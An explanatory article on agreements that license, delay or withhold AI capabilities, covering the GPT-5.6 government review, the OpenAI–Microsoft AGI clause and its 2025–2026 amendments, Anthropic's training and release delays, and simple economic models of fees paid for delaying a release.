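# Agreements that license, delay or withhold AI capabilities

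## What these agreements are and who makes them

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI announced a family of AI models called GPT-5.6 and gave access only to a small group of partners. The US government had asked it to limit access, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI made the models generally available thirteen days later, after a government review, as Stan reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026).

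These agreements set who may use an AI capability, from what date and on what condition. Developers of advanced AI sign or accept them with investors, customers and governments, and could do so with one another. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. A developer can restrict a capability without restricting the model, for example by selling the model to everyone but refusing most customers its help with hacking. General release is when any ordinary customer can use the model. An early access programme gives selected organisations the model before general release, or instead of it.

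A licence is permission to use or sell a technology that someone else owns. Under an exclusive licence, the owner also promises not to grant that right to others. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology until April 2026, when the two companies made it non-exclusive (OpenAI, 2026). In a withholding agreement, the developer promises not to release a capability, or to keep it from certain parties, for a time or until a condition is met.

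The exclusion period is the time during which everyone outside the chosen group lacks access to the capability. For GPT-5.6 it lasted thirteen days. The end condition is the date or event that ends the exclusive right or the promise to withhold. For GPT-5.6 it was the end of the government's review rather than a fixed date, so on 26 June OpenAI could only tell customers to expect wider access "in the coming weeks".

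### Why developers can withhold a capability

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer uses to turn a request into an answer. The developer can keep the weights on machines it controls and sell the answers over the internet, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. Most of what a developer can promise about access depends on this choice.

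With hosted access, every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can count it, charge for it, inspect it or refuse it. OpenAI priced Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model, at $5 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $30 per million output tokens. Automatic classifiers check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology while the model is generating its answer. If a classifier flags a likely violation, the system may pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and an answer that fails the review never reaches the user. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the account. OpenAI combines these checks with different levels of access for different users, so it can withhold the most sensitive capabilities from most accounts while still letting some defenders use them.

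A host can also switch a model off. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* reports that it did so after the US Commerce Secretary wrote that the company needed a federal licence before "foreign persons" could use them. Fable 5 was already publicly available.

These agreements cannot work once a model's weights are public. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on private hardware and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer can host a model first and publish its weights later, but not the reverse, so a promise to withhold them has to come before publication. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies in a mathematical model and applies a one-time penalty to open release because it cannot be undone.

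Hosting also depends on keeping the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, intending to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

Even perfect security keeps a capability only from people who cannot get a substitute, meaning another model good enough for the same task. The routes Commey lists include independent development, theft, leaks, access bought through an intermediary, a release by a competitor or foreign developer, and distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Whether a model is a substitute depends on the task. For example, it may match the withheld model at finding software flaws but be unable to carry out an intrusion on its own.

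A promise to withhold a capability is less useful if well-resourced attackers find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do, because it then delays the defenders more than the attackers. Even in that case, Commey does not conclude that release is the better policy, since publication also equips casual misusers who would otherwise have had nothing.

### Who is on the other side

What the developer gets for its promise, and who ends up without the capability, depends largely on the other party.

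| Other party | What the developer promises | What it gets in return | Who goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor or cloud partner | Rights to use or sell its models, sometimes exclusive or ahead of others | Capital, computing power, distribution | Rival clouds and their customers |
| Selected customers | Access before general release, or instead of it | Fees, test results, research findings | All other customers |
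| Government | A later or narrower release | Official support for wider release, less risk of a formal order | Customers outside the approved group |
| Competitor | To slow down, or to stay out of a market | The same restraint from the other side, or money | Customers of both companies |

An investor or cloud partner normally has a written contract that specifies dates. A partner can keep some advantages after giving up exclusivity. For example, OpenAI's products still ship first on Microsoft's cloud, except for capabilities that Microsoft does not support.

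Selected customers may provide the developer with information as well as money. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI needed real users to find out whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an early access programme for Mythos, a model the company unveiled in April 2026 and declined to release to the public.

Government requests are harder to describe as contracts, because a developer may find them difficult to refuse. OpenAI said it complied with one such request because this was "the strongest path to broader availability", but added that such a process should not become the long-term default. Sources differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI said it shared the partners' participation with the government. According to press reports of a staff memo, relayed by Gizmodo, officials were approving access "customer by customer".

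Competitors could promise each other to slow down, or one could pay another to wait. When an established seller pays a would-be competitor and this delays the competitor's entry, economists call it a reverse payment. For example, the only seller of an AI code-auditing tool might pay a start-up $50 million to hold back a competing tool for a year. Both firms may profit, but customers would lose a year of choice and probably pay more.

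Two training pauses in 2026 resemble this type of agreement but do not clearly belong to it, because companies can pause at about the same time without promising each other anything. Executives of Anthropic and OpenAI signed an open letter asking for government help to build a mechanism for slowing frontier AI development, and both companies endorsed the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that each company then announced a training pause, which some in the industry saw as a direct result of the letter.

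### When a developer decides alone

When a developer makes an agreement, another party can object if the developer breaks it. A developer that simply decides to wait has no obligation to anyone to keep waiting and can end the delay whenever it likes. News reports often fail to distinguish the two, and sometimes one release involves both.

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in four sizes in February 2019. It worried that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, so it released the model in stages. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI had no obligation to outsiders to follow this schedule. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives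 an insider account of the staged release.

Alongside it, though, OpenAI made real agreements with Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Partners got the model under a signed non-commercial contract, a secure interface to the larger versions, or both. In return, OpenAI got research that informed its release decisions. In Cornell's survey, for instance, text from the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down. That small difference made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model, and it did so even though Middlebury had shown that extremist groups could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda.

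Several groups replicated GPT-2 during the nine months before OpenAI released the full version. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. A student at the Technical University of Munich built a copy but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. When OpenAI released the full version, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it conceded that it could not know of every threat. The lack of strong evidence would be expected if the delay had worked, but also if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous, so it doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile.

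Anthropic has unilaterally delayed its models more than once. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. In an essay on 30 November 2026, he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The stated purpose was to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if its safety progress by January was unsatisfactory.

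Anthropic's six-week delay applied to pretraining, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly presents it as a postponed release. Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models, for no fixed period, until its misuse classifiers improve. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes the two steps. Delaying pretraining withholds nothing that exists yet, whereas the release pause can keep customers from using a finished model. Constantin also reports that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving future models.

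Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral". Anthropic therefore both sets the criteria for the January review and judges the result. It still gives something up by delaying. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors seem not to have minded much, since Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but a one-day price movement is weak evidence about the cost of waiting.

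### Some ideas from economics

Economists who study bargaining start from the outside option, which is what a party gets without an agreement. Suppose a developer could earn $400 million by selling a model to everybody, and a cloud company would gain $600 million from having it exclusively. Any price between those figures leaves both better off. If a substitute then appears that would earn the cloud company $250 million without a deal, the most it will pay for exclusivity falls to $350 million, and the developer does better selling to everybody.

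Discounting means valuing a later benefit at less than the same benefit today. Commey uses an illustrative rate of 0.35 a year, at which $100 million received after *t* years is worth 100 × e^(−0.35*t*) million dollars now. That is about $96 million if the money arrives six weeks late and $70 million if it arrives a year late. Any loss from falling behind rivals in the meantime is additional.

Commitment is the ability to bind oneself to a promise one may later want to break. Suppose a developer promises a partner six months of exclusive access to a model, but a rival launches in the second month, and general release would now earn more than the partner is paying. If the developer can break the promise without consequence, a sensible partner will anticipate this and pay less at the start. Commey's model lets the laboratory commit to whatever release policy and timing it announces, so this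 problem doesn't arise. Real agreements need penalties, or a developer with a reputation worth keeping, to make such promises credible.

Finally, both parties may know something that they cannot prove. A fact is verifiable if an outside adjudicator, such as a court or an arbitration panel, could establish it. For example, a contract might end an exclusion period once a model's safeguards are "adequate". After a month of use, engineers on both sides may know that they are, but neither side can enforce the clause without an agreed test or records that a judge could assess. A clause that ends the period on a fixed date needs no such evidence. A claim that only one side can judge, such as a developer's word that its unreleased model is too dangerous to sell, is even harder to prove. Economists call such a claim cheap talk when making it has no direct consequences for the developer and nobody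 can check it. A buyer learns little from it if the developer would have said the same about a harmless model.

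## Exclusive licences and the conditions that end them

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning a system that does most valuable work better than people do. Such a condition is hard to enforce because nobody can prove that it has been met. The companies first agreed on it in 2019, changed the terms several times and largely replaced them with dates in April 2026. No other exclusive licence in AI has such a long public record, though some of that record consists of press reports about documents that the companies kept private.

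### The 2019 partnership and the GPT-3 licence

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and its Azure service became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed a lot of money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its "preferred partner" for bringing them to market.

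OpenAI did not have to license any particular model to Microsoft. "OpenAI has the option but not the obligation to license any given technology," its co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019). On that account, OpenAI could have withheld a model it thought dangerous from Microsoft as well as from everyone else. The only exclusivity it announced in 2019 covered where it bought computing, not who could sell its models.

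In September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 and use it to build products for its customers. GPT-3 was a text generator with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on a Microsoft supercomputer. OpenAI (2020) described a licence for Microsoft's own products and services, without using the word "exclusive". It assured customers that they would keep their access through its API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a hosted model. OpenAI had opened the API in June and had already received tens of thousands of applications.

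The licence was therefore exclusive in a narrow sense. A small software company could still go to OpenAI to build an application on GPT-3, but if "exclusively" had its usual meaning, Google or Amazon could not get a licence like Microsoft's.

### How AGI would have ended Microsoft's rights

Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), such as its models and the methods behind them, did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI). A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its mission was to ensure that AGI benefited all of humanity. OpenAI left AGI out of the deal because promising it to an investor in advance could have defeated that purpose. According to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, OpenAI stated on its website that the non-profit's board would determine when the company had attained AGI.

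The 36-page contract from 2019 became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A judge would struggle to apply this definition because it is unclear whether manual work counts and whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. When OpenAI announced the partnership, it described AGI differently, as a system that masters a field as well as the world's experts do, and masters more fields than any one person. A model could meet that standard and still be unable to do most paid work.

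In 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion, and the companies reportedly added a profit-based test for AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report from The Information about documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to that report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes the test, called "Sufficient AGI", as an addition to the original clause. If OpenAI's board determined, using a method Microsoft had approved, that its AI could generate those profits, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end. Microsoft's own share of profits was capped at $92 billion at the time.

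Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI actually had to earn the money. The Decoder reports that it did not, but its article *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes systems that must generate the returns. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so a test of actual profits would have protected Microsoft for years. A test of potential profits could have depended on a forecast. Profit is also a poor measure of general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from fairly ordinary software with enough customers, or it could build an AGI and sell it cheaply.

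The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. If so, an AGI declaration by OpenAI could have cut Microsoft off from its main source of advanced models while it was still barred from building an AGI itself.

Press reports later alleged that OpenAI's executives had discussed declaring AGI early, by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer and calling it AGI. Futurism attributes this to the Wall Street Journal's sources, while Windows Central credits The Information. These accounts are second-hand, and executives can discuss an option without intending to use it. Such an agent would also not obviously meet a definition of AGI that covers most valuable work. But OpenAI had a motive, since ending Microsoft's exclusive rights would have let OpenAI sell its products through other clouds.

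Windows Central reports that Microsoft was concerned about a premature declaration. It could have sued OpenAI for acting in bad faith, but the case might have taken a very long time. Some Microsoft executives had been sceptical of the clause when the company agreed to it, but they accepted it because Microsoft was behind in AI.

### The October 2025 terms

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to become a for-profit business, and it and Microsoft amended their partnership to allow this. OpenAI (2025) announced the new agreement on 28 October. Microsoft supported the restructuring and ended up with about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In exchange for these and other terms, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, which had let Microsoft take on new work before OpenAI could offer it to another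 provider.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Declaring AGI could therefore no longer end Microsoft's access altogether, but it would still have ended the exclusivity of Microsoft's IP rights and Azure's position as the only cloud for OpenAI's API.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research had a different end condition, and would end when the expert panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI defined research as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, including models intended only for internal use or research. The definition excluded model architecture, weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and IP related to data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft's rights to those did not expire with its research rights.

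This distinction could matter if a developer does not release its best models. On a plain reading, Microsoft could lose its rights to an internal OpenAI model after 2030 but keep its rights to a released one for another two years. But the public terms are not entirely clear, because they count internal models as research but exclude model weights from that category.

Under the revenue share, each company would keep paying the other a portion of its income from certain sales until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI said only that the payments would be spread over a longer period.

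Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI was declared, its models would face limits on computing power. OpenAI gave no figure for these limits, but said they were significantly larger than the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

Several smaller changes gave OpenAI more freedom:

- It could develop products with other companies. If customers used such a product through an API, it had to run exclusively on Azure; other products could run on any cloud.
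- It could offer its API to US national security customers on any cloud.
- It could release models with public weights if they met certain capability criteria, which it did not specify.
- Microsoft's rights no longer covered OpenAI's consumer hardware.

OpenAI still decided when to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel now had to verify the declaration. The companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed the agreement on a podcast without agreeing on a definition of AGI or a timeline. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged, as Willison records.

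### What changed in April 2026

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft published the same list of new terms. The table compares these with the October terms. "Not mentioned" means the companies did not address the earlier term in their April announcement, so it may or may not survive.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
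| Rights to research methods | Until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API on Azure only until AGI, apart from national security customers | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure in most cases |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Part of the revenue-share agreement | Ended |
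| Microsoft's own AGI work | Allowed, with compute limits if it used OpenAI's IP before AGI was declared | Not mentioned |
| Expert panel | Had to verify OpenAI's declaration | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. That is clearly right for the payments. AGI also no longer determines when Microsoft's exclusivity ends, because it has already ended. It is less certain that the clause no longer applies to the research rights and compute limits. Unless the companies changed those terms without announcing it, the panel could still have something to decide.

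Both sides gained from the amendment. OpenAI can sell through Microsoft's competitors, and its payments to Microsoft are capped. Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI and no longer risks losing OpenAI's payments if AGI is declared. Microsoft's exclusivity may already have been difficult to maintain. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon had announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a separate deal, and that Microsoft hinted at disputing that deal but did not challenge it in court.

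### Who gains from declaring AGI

Before October 2025, OpenAI itself judged whether it had reached AGI, and an early declaration would have freed it from its obligations. Microsoft would have preferred a later one. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* calls a contractual dispute almost inevitable given these conflicting interests, the opaque agreement and the huge sums involved.

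A made-up example shows why a vague definition is dangerous. Suppose a developer pays its partner $4 billion a year until AGI and could earn an extra $2 billion a year by selling through other clouds. Ending the contract a year early is worth $6 billion to the developer. If it declares AGI, the partner will sue. The case will cost the developer $0.2 billion, and if it loses, the contract will continue and it will owe $3 billion in damages. Let *p* be the chance that the declaration survives in court. Declaring early is profitable on average if

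6*p* − 3(1 − *p*) − 0.2 > 0

This holds when *p*, the developer's chance of winning, is above about 36%. The developer only needs a definition of AGI loose enough to give it that chance, even if it doesn't believe that it has built AGI.

If the licence ends on a fixed date, *p* is practically zero, because no court will accept in 2029 that a contract running through 2030 has already expired. The developer would therefore expect to lose $3.2 billion by claiming that it had. Neither company can bring the date forward on its own, and both can estimate in advance what the remaining years are worth.

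An expert panel should also reduce *p* for a premature declaration if its members are independent and have clear criteria. But it does not prevent a late one, because under the October 2025 terms the panel's role was to verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. The companies announced no way for Microsoft or the panel to start the process.

OpenAI might have had reasons to wait before declaring AGI. The compute limits on Microsoft's use of OpenAI's IP applied only before a declaration, so declaring AGI would have freed a potential competitor from those limits. A declaration could also have attracted unwelcome attention from regulators. Microsoft's interests did not entirely favour delay, because a declaration would have ended its exclusivity but, by lifting the compute limits, given it more freedom to build AGI with OpenAI's technology.

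The drawback of a fixed date is that it doesn't change with events. OpenAI originally excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence so that its non-profit could decide what to do with it. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will have rights to it through 2032, which the 2019 terms would have prevented. The companies made the contract easier to enforce partly by giving up that protection.

Some events are nearly as easy to prove as a date. For example, accountants can add up OpenAI's payments to show whether they have reached the new cap. A contract can also combine an event with a date, as the research clause did. In January 2026, five years of research rights depended on whether the panel verified AGI. By mid-2030, only six months of rights would depend on it, so the companies would have much less reason to dispute the panel's decision.

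### Which clauses limit public access

Most of these clauses determine who sells OpenAI's models, not whether the public can use them. When Microsoft licensed GPT-3, other customers kept their access through OpenAI. Azure's exclusivity determined which cloud company hosted the API and earned money from it, but customers could still use the API.

That could still be an obstacle for customers who had to use another cloud, and the exception for US national security agencies suggests that it was one for them. Under the current rule, products generally ship first on Azure, so customers on other clouds may have to wait. OpenAI and Microsoft have not announced how long Azure's head start lasts. Few customers would notice a one-day delay, but a six-month delay would effectively be an exclusion period for those who cannot switch to Azure.

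The clause on public weights has a more direct effect. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was "now able" to release models with public weights if they met the capability criteria, which implies that the contract had previously restricted it. Under this clause, the public might be unable to download a model that OpenAI wanted to publish, and customers would then have only hosted access.

Restrictions on Microsoft's own AGI work can also affect the public by preventing a model from being built. The reported ban until 2030 would have removed one possible supplier of AGI. The compute limits that followed were milder because Microsoft could avoid them by not using OpenAI's IP.

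The licence originally excluded AGI, which left OpenAI's board to decide whether to release it to everyone, sell it through another company or withhold it.

### Exclusivity in other AI deals

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models through their clouds, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). None of them can therefore have an exclusive right to sell Anthropic's models in general, like the one Microsoft's cloud once had for OpenAI's API.

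Anthropic must spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to an amended filing for its stock market listing. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the computing capacity. These commitments guarantee each cloud company a customer but don't give it control over who else can sell Anthropic's models.

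Narrower exclusive terms could still exist, such as for a single product or the first few weeks after a release. Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements filed with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The redactions include chip prices and the revenue targets attached to some of Google's funding, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

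Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX gives it exclusive use of computers rather than models. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on SpaceX's prospectus, reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in two data-centre clusters. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the deal as exclusive access to SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and puts its total value above $40 billion. Other developers cannot train models on the computers Anthropic has reserved, but the deal doesn't restrict who can use Anthropic's models.

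Either company can also cancel the SpaceX agreement with 90 days' notice, without having to prove that anything has happened. That leaves little to argue about, but it means the exclusivity is not very secure. Three months of payments come to $3.75 billion, less than a tenth of the contract's reported value, and either company can cancel the rest.

OpenAI supplied its models under contract to Cursor, a coding assistant. After SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion, OpenAI announced that it would stop, according to The Information's *OpenAI Pulls Its AI Models From SpaceX-Owned Cursor*. OpenAI said it did not trust the new owner because other Musk companies had allegedly violated contracts. That reason is harder to prove than a change of ownership, which a court can easily establish. Cursor's users could still get OpenAI's models elsewhere, so they lost only a convenient way of using them.

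## Payments tied to the date of release

A developer that delays a release loses the income it would have earned during the delay, so anyone who wants the delay may have to pay for it. A competitor might pay to protect its sales, or a software company might pay for time to fix its products before a tool for finding their flaws goes on sale. The price depends on what each side would gain or lose from the release, and on how soon someone else will offer a substitute. The timing of the payment can also affect whether the developer keeps its promise.

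### Forms of payment

In a version of the hypothetical code-auditing example with larger sums, the start-up could earn $200 million a year by selling its tool, and the established company offers it $150 million to wait a year.

If the established company pays a lump sum on signing, the start-up could release its tool the next day and keep both the payment and the sales, so the contract needs a penalty for early release. The established company also gets no refund if a third company launches an equivalent tool in the second month.

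One possible penalty is a clawback, a clause that makes the developer repay some or all of the money if it releases early. If the start-up must return the full $150 million even for a release in the last month, it has a strong reason to wait. If it must return only the share for the remaining time, releasing with a month left would cost it $12.5 million and bring in nearly $17 million of sales. A clawback also does little if the start-up has already spent the money.

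With escrow, an independent party holds the money until an agreed date. This prevents the start-up from taking the payment and then breaking its promise, and the established company from refusing to pay after getting its year. The incentive to wait grows as the date approaches, because releasing a month early would forfeit $150 million to gain the same $17 million of sales. But a start-up that is short of cash might reject the offer because it would have no sales or payment for a year.

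A start-up can be paid a monthly fee to delay releasing a tool. Each month it compares the fee with what it could earn from selling the tool, and it waits as long as the fee is higher. If demand grows, a fee that was high enough in January may be too low by June. Monthly fees can also reward slow work. If the delay lasts until the start-up completes a safety test, it receives another payment for every extra month the test takes.

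Some buyers might want the right to cancel at any time. If payment is due only at the end, the established company could then cancel in the eleventh month and get most of the delay for nothing. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) describes a similar problem with customers who can leave an AI provider whenever they like. If a customer pays only when every task has succeeded, and leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid. The provider therefore has no reason to use its better and more expensive model.

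A milestone payment is due when a specified event happens, such as a release, a test result or a revenue figure. A bonus for releasing a model encourages the developer to hurry, perhaps by cutting testing short, while a bonus for passing an independent safety test encourages it to do safety work.

A buyer usually can't see how much effort a developer puts into safety. Economists call such effort a hidden action. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) explain in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* that the buyer has to tie the payment to an outcome it can observe. That outcome should be much more likely if the developer has made the effort. Suppose safety work costs $10 million and raises the chance of passing a test from 30% to 90%. If the buyer offers a bonus of *B* for passing, doing the work raises the developer's expected bonus by 0.6*B*, so *B* must be at least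 $16.7 million to cover the cost. A payment only for waiting a year gives the developer no incentive to do safety work, however large it is, because the developer can collect it either way.

### The range of acceptable fees

A simple model gives the lowest fee a developer should accept and the highest a buyer should pay. The developer earns π a year from release. The buyer loses *L* a year once the capability is on the market, whoever sells it. Substitutes arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, so the chance that none has appeared by time *t* is *e*^(−λ*t*). Once one appears, the developer earns nothing more from the capability. Both sides discount future money at a rate *r*, and the developer promises to delay release for a time *T*.

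Waiting costs the developer nothing once a substitute exists. At time *t* it therefore gives up π with probability *e*^(−λ*t*), and money at that date is worth *e*^(−*rt*) times as much as money today. The expected cost at that moment, in today's money, is π*e*^(−(*r*+λ)*t*) a year. Adding this up from the start of the delay to *T* gives

lowest acceptable fee = π(1 − *e*^(−(*r*+λ)*T*)) / (*r* + λ)

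After *T* the developer can sell the capability exactly as if it had released it at the start, so later earnings don't affect the fee. The buyer avoids its loss over the same period and with the same probabilities, which gives

highest fee the buyer will pay = *L*(1 − *e*^(−(*r*+λ)*T*)) / (*r* + λ)

The two formulas differ only in having *L* in place of π, so a deal is possible only if *L* is greater than π, whatever *T* is. Shortening the delay lowers the price, but it doesn't make a deal possible if the developer would lose more than the buyer gains.

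In the hypothetical case, π is $200 million, *L* is $300 million and *r* is 0.1. The table shows the range of fees both sides would accept if one substitute arrives per year on average, and the range if none ever arrives.

| Length of delay | λ = 1 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $77m to $115m | $98m to $146m |
| 1 year | $121m to $182m | $190m to $285m |
| 2 years | $162m to $243m | $363m to $544m |
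| Permanent | $182m to $273m | $2,000m to $3,000m |

When λ is 1, a second year adds only about $40–61 million to the price, because there is a 63% chance that a substitute will appear during the first year. If one does, the second year of waiting costs the developer nothing and is worth nothing to the buyer. For the same reason, a promise never to release the tool costs only about 50% more than a one-year delay. Without substitutes, it would cost more than ten times as much as the one-year delay.

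The model leaves out the advantage of being first. Customers who have built their work around one tool may not switch to another, so a developer that waits a year could permanently lose some of them. If that loss exceeded about $61 million, no fee for a one-year delay would suit both sides, unless the buyer kept those customers and could therefore pay more.

A release can also help competitors build substitutes sooner, because they can study the product or train their own models on its answers. A developer that waits would then keep some of its lead, so it might accept a smaller payment than the formula suggests.

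### Fees that stop when a substitute appears

Nobody knows λ in advance, and the two sides may disagree about it. Suppose the start-up expects a substitute in four years on average (λ = 0.25) and the established company expects one in six months on average (λ = 2). The start-up will want at least $169 million for a one-year delay, but the established company will pay at most $125 million. They can't agree on a lump sum, even though the established company's yearly loss is $100 million more than the start-up's yearly earnings. Both also have a reason to misstate their forecasts, since a longer lead justifies a higher fee.

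The established company can pay the start-up a monthly fee to wait, with the fee and the start-up's promise both ending when a substitute appears. Neither company then has to forecast when that will happen. Until it does, waiting costs the start-up about $16.7 million a month and saves the established company $25 million, so a monthly fee of $20 million leaves both better off. If a substitute appears after two months, the established company has paid $40 million in total. If none appears all year, it has paid $240 million and avoided a loss of $300 million.

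The two companies could still argue about whether a rival product is good enough to count as a substitute. They can avoid most of these disputes by letting the buyer cancel at any time, provided that the developer can then release immediately. While there is no real substitute, cancelling would save the buyer $20 million a month but cost it $25 million, so it has no reason to pretend that there is one. Once a real substitute appears, the buyer is paying for nothing and will cancel, so neither company has to prove that the rival product is good enough.

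This works less well if the developer needs time to prepare a launch. If it needs three months to hire staff and reserve computers before it can sell the tool, the buyer could cancel and get three more months of delay for free. Requiring three months' notice would solve this, although the buyer might then have to pay for three months after a substitute appears.

### Why an incumbent can outbid an entrant

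Economists call an established seller an incumbent and a newcomer an entrant. In the code-auditing example, suppose the incumbent makes a profit of $500 million a year while it has the market to itself. If the start-up enters, they compete on price and each makes $200 million a year. The incumbent loses $300 million a year and the start-up gains only $200 million, because competition reduces their combined profits from $500 million to $400 million. The incumbent can therefore afford to pay the start-up more than the start-up would earn by entering.

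Richard Gilbert and David Newbery applied this reasoning to patents in 1982, arguing that a monopolist could have an incentive to outspend its rivals in a patent race even if the rivals were better at research. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this result assumes nobody can sell a patent after winning it. If patents are for sale, the more efficient entrant always wins the race.

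If Salant's objection is right, a different firm does the research, but customers don't necessarily benefit, since an incumbent could buy the patent and remain the only seller. A payment for delay could have the same effect. The start-up, which is better at building the tool, develops it, and the incumbent then pays to keep it off the market. The incumbent also takes less risk than it would in a research race, where it could spend heavily and discover nothing.

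The incumbent's advantage disappears if the new product mostly attracts new customers. If the start-up's tool is cheap enough for thousands of small companies that had never paid for an audit, it might earn $400 million a year and cost the incumbent only $100 million. No fee for delay would then suit both the start-up and the incumbent. Payments for delay are therefore most likely when a new product would mainly take customers from an existing one, and when much of the benefit to users would come from lower prices.

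Paying off several entrants is also harder than paying off one. Suppose two start-ups have equivalent tools. If one agrees to wait, the other becomes the only challenger and can earn $200 million a year, so each can demand at least that much to wait. Together they would cost the incumbent at least $400 million a year, more than the $300 million it is trying to protect. Paying only one would be pointless because the other would enter anyway.

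Payments may also encourage more companies to seek them. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, complained that makers of generic drugs were racing to be the first to get paid to stay out of the market. In AI, a start-up could similarly build a rival tool mainly in the hope that the incumbent would pay to keep it off the market.

### What drug makers paid for delay

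Drug makers' reverse payments are the best-documented case of one company paying another to delay a product. A generic drug is a chemically identical and usually much cheaper version of a branded one. Its maker can try to sell it before the brand's patents expire by arguing that the patents are invalid or that the generic doesn't infringe them. Brand-name companies normally sue, and some have ended or suspended the dispute by paying the generic company to wait.

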